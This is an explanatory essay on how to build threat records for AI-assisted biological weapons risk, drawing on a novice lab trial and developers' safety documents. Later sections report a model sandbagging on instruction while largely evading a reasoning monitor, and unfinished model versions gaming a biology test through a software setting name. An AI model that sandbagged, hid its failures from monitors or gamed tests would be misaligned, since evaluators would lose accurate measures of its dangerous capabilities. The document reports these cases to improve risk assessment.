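The record below is an example that a fictional assessor fills in on 18 February 2026, the date on the trial's report. The trial and its numbers are real, but the threshold, owner and residual risk entry are fictional. The actor, goal and steps follow the misuse-case template, and most of the other fields come from the software threat model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | Models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered from 26 June to 22 August 2025, without safety filters |
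| Actor | An adult with almost no laboratory experience who works alone |
| Goal | Make a known biological weapon and use it |
| Steps | 1. Plan. 2. Obtain materials and a laboratory. 3. Do the laboratory work. 4. Use the weapon. |
| Assumptions | Step 3 is a main obstacle; the trial's tasks are a fair substitute for it; participants use the models as well as a real attacker would |
| Existing alternatives | Search engines, videos, textbooks and forums |
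| Test | Randomised trial of step 3 with 153 novices |
| Result | 5.2 percent completed the core tasks with models and 6.6 percent without; plausible ratios run from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Threshold | Models at least double the share of novices who succeed |
| Safeguard | Filters that block requests for help with weapons; the trial did not test them |
| Residual risk | Unknown, because the result fits both sides of the threshold and the trial left out steps 2 and 4 |
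| Owner | The head of biological risk assessment, by name |
| Reopen if | A more capable model or tool appears; evidence contradicts an assumption; a safeguard fails or turns out to be off; someone attempts real misuse |

### The trial behind the result

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

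Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used an AI model.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with a model completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model, the data are consistent with between about 1.6 and 17 percent succeeding with one.

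The range is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of model users succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. Model users also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people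 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is still a good reason not to summarise the trial as "models don't help".

The trial also casts doubt on the assumption that participants used the models as well as an attacker would. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed much.

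The assessor can't write "below threshold" in this record, because a ratio of 2 lies well inside the confidence interval, and there isn't enough evidence to write "above threshold" either. A software tester who got an unclear result would run the test again, which here would take another eight weeks and many more participants.

### Why later models reopen the record

The first reopening event occurred before the results came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting on the risks of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

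Test scores have since risen, though unevenly. OpenAI's Astra card includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra scored about 58 percent on a virology troubleshooting test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but did no better than its predecessor on two other biology tests. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

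These findings justify repeating the trial but can't replace it. Mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on some biology tests, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two newer trials of how much a model helps people, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. The assessor should add both to the record and check whether participants did any physical laboratory work, since Hong and colleagues found that most earlier public studies had tested only planning and information gathering.

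New evidence could also overturn an assumption. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people don't learn from texts, as a barrier to attackers. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A single case from chemistry doesn't show that biology is easy for novices, and the low success rates in the trial suggest that it is hard for them. But a determined attacker can practise for longer than the trial's 156 hours.

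Assessors should reopen the record when real misuse occurs, even if the model has not changed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Such cases can show whether the people who seek help resemble the novice described in the record.

### What developers publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

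The table compares those policies, and more recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the worked record.

| Field | Twelve policies | Recent documents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Not expected in a general policy | Present: OpenAI's card names the model and logs corrections; Anthropic's Risk Reports have a coverage date |
| Actor, goal and steps | Vague: only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal steps | Actor and goal present: a novice and a known threat |
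| Assumptions | Mostly missing for safeguards against loss of control | Partly present: OpenAI states its hypothesis about laboratory skill |
| Existing alternatives | Vague: some companies compare their models with competitors' models or other tools | Vague: OpenAI's four tests for novice help use experts' scores, not novices without the model |
| Threshold | Vague: phrases such as "meaningful uplift" | Numerical for each OpenAI test, vague for the danger itself |
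| Safeguard | Listed, but without a measurable target such as a maximum jailbreak rate | Described, with some measured rates |
| Residual risk | No company shows that it stays within a stated limit | Anthropic's policy requires an analysis for each threat model |
| Reopening events | Mostly weak: seven companies score 10 percent or less on how often they test | Present in Anthropic's policy, but incomplete |

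The recent documents are better than the policies alone would suggest, and OpenAI's result field is the most detailed. Astra's card gives a score of 63 percent on one test of tacit knowledge, against a threshold of 80. The score rises to 90 if refusals count as correct answers, which OpenAI does because a model may refuse a question it could answer. Without this adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four thresholds instead of three. The card includes both figures, so readers can judge the adjustment. By contrast, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's help to would-be weapon makers as "limited", with some uncertainty, and an assessor can't compare that word with a numerical threshold.

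Anthropic's policy comes closest to listing the events that would reopen a threat record. The company publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The internal-use trigger doesn't include biological risks. Neither trigger covers a failed assumption or actual misuse, so those could wait up to six months for the next regular report.

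### Which fields keep their meaning

Version, assumptions, owner and reopening events mean the same in software and AI records, but some of these entries need more information for AI. A software team attaches each test result to one version of its product. In the trial, participants could switch among models from three companies, so no developer can record the result as a finding about its own model. The version entry in an AI record should also include the tools and filters.

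An AI record also needs to state the assumption that the system does as well as it can on the test. Testers of the photo site don't have to assume this. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all for the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that its ordinary scores are too low. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did the same without being told to.

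The owner is the person who watches for reopening events and updates the record, who may not be the executive who approves a release.

"Mitigated" has to mean something different in a threat record for an AI capability. The photo company can close its bug once the permission check works, but an AI developer can only give the safeguard's success rate, and must also state where the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A safeguard field that read "filters on" in February 2026 would have been wrong for those chats, however well the filters worked elsewhere.

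A developer can get closer to the software meaning by blocking a whole subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate biologists lose the model's help as a result, so the record should list that loss beside the safeguard.

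The meaning of "complete" also changes, because an AI assessor has no fixed set of pairs to finish. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that this threat modeling is sufficient. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that safeguards against eight expected dangers provide little evidence about a ninth. Under a more modest definition, a record would be complete when each listed scenario has evidence, an owner and a date for the next review.

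The comparison with existing alternatives has no software counterpart. The missing permission check is a flaw in the photo site whether or not a stranger could get the pictures elsewhere. The trial needed 76 people without AI models to show what the models added, and the researchers had to block even the AI summaries in search engines to get that baseline. Those summaries are now part of ordinary internet use, so the baseline rises as the models improve, as it does on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A record could compare the capability both with today's tools and with those of a fixed year.

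### Can a tidy form hide weak evidence?

A threat record can have every field filled in and still contain a weak argument. The chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report has separate sections for the threat model, the relevant models, their capabilities, the mitigations, the overall risk and future plans, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the chapter's conclusion inadequately supported. A weak argument is harder to notice than an empty field because the reader has to study the entry to find it. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the August report, which he thinks concedes several objections without changing its conclusions.

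Precise numbers can hide problems too. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each question had from the name of a setting in the test software. Forms also make it easy to reuse old tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment, says MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than one from May 2026. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with people, and commission independent assessments.

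For these reasons, the result field should require more detail, but the form is still worth keeping. An entry that read "no significant difference" would make the novice trial look reassuring, while the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 shows that the question is still open. Before the test, assessors should also record which result would change the decision and what success rates the test needs to give a clear answer. Hong and colleagues planned for enough successes, but the work proved harder for novices than pilot tests had suggested. Listing the planned rates beside the actual ones would show readers how far the trial fell short. Assessors will also be tempted to write "low" unless the form accepts "unknown", with a date for the next test.
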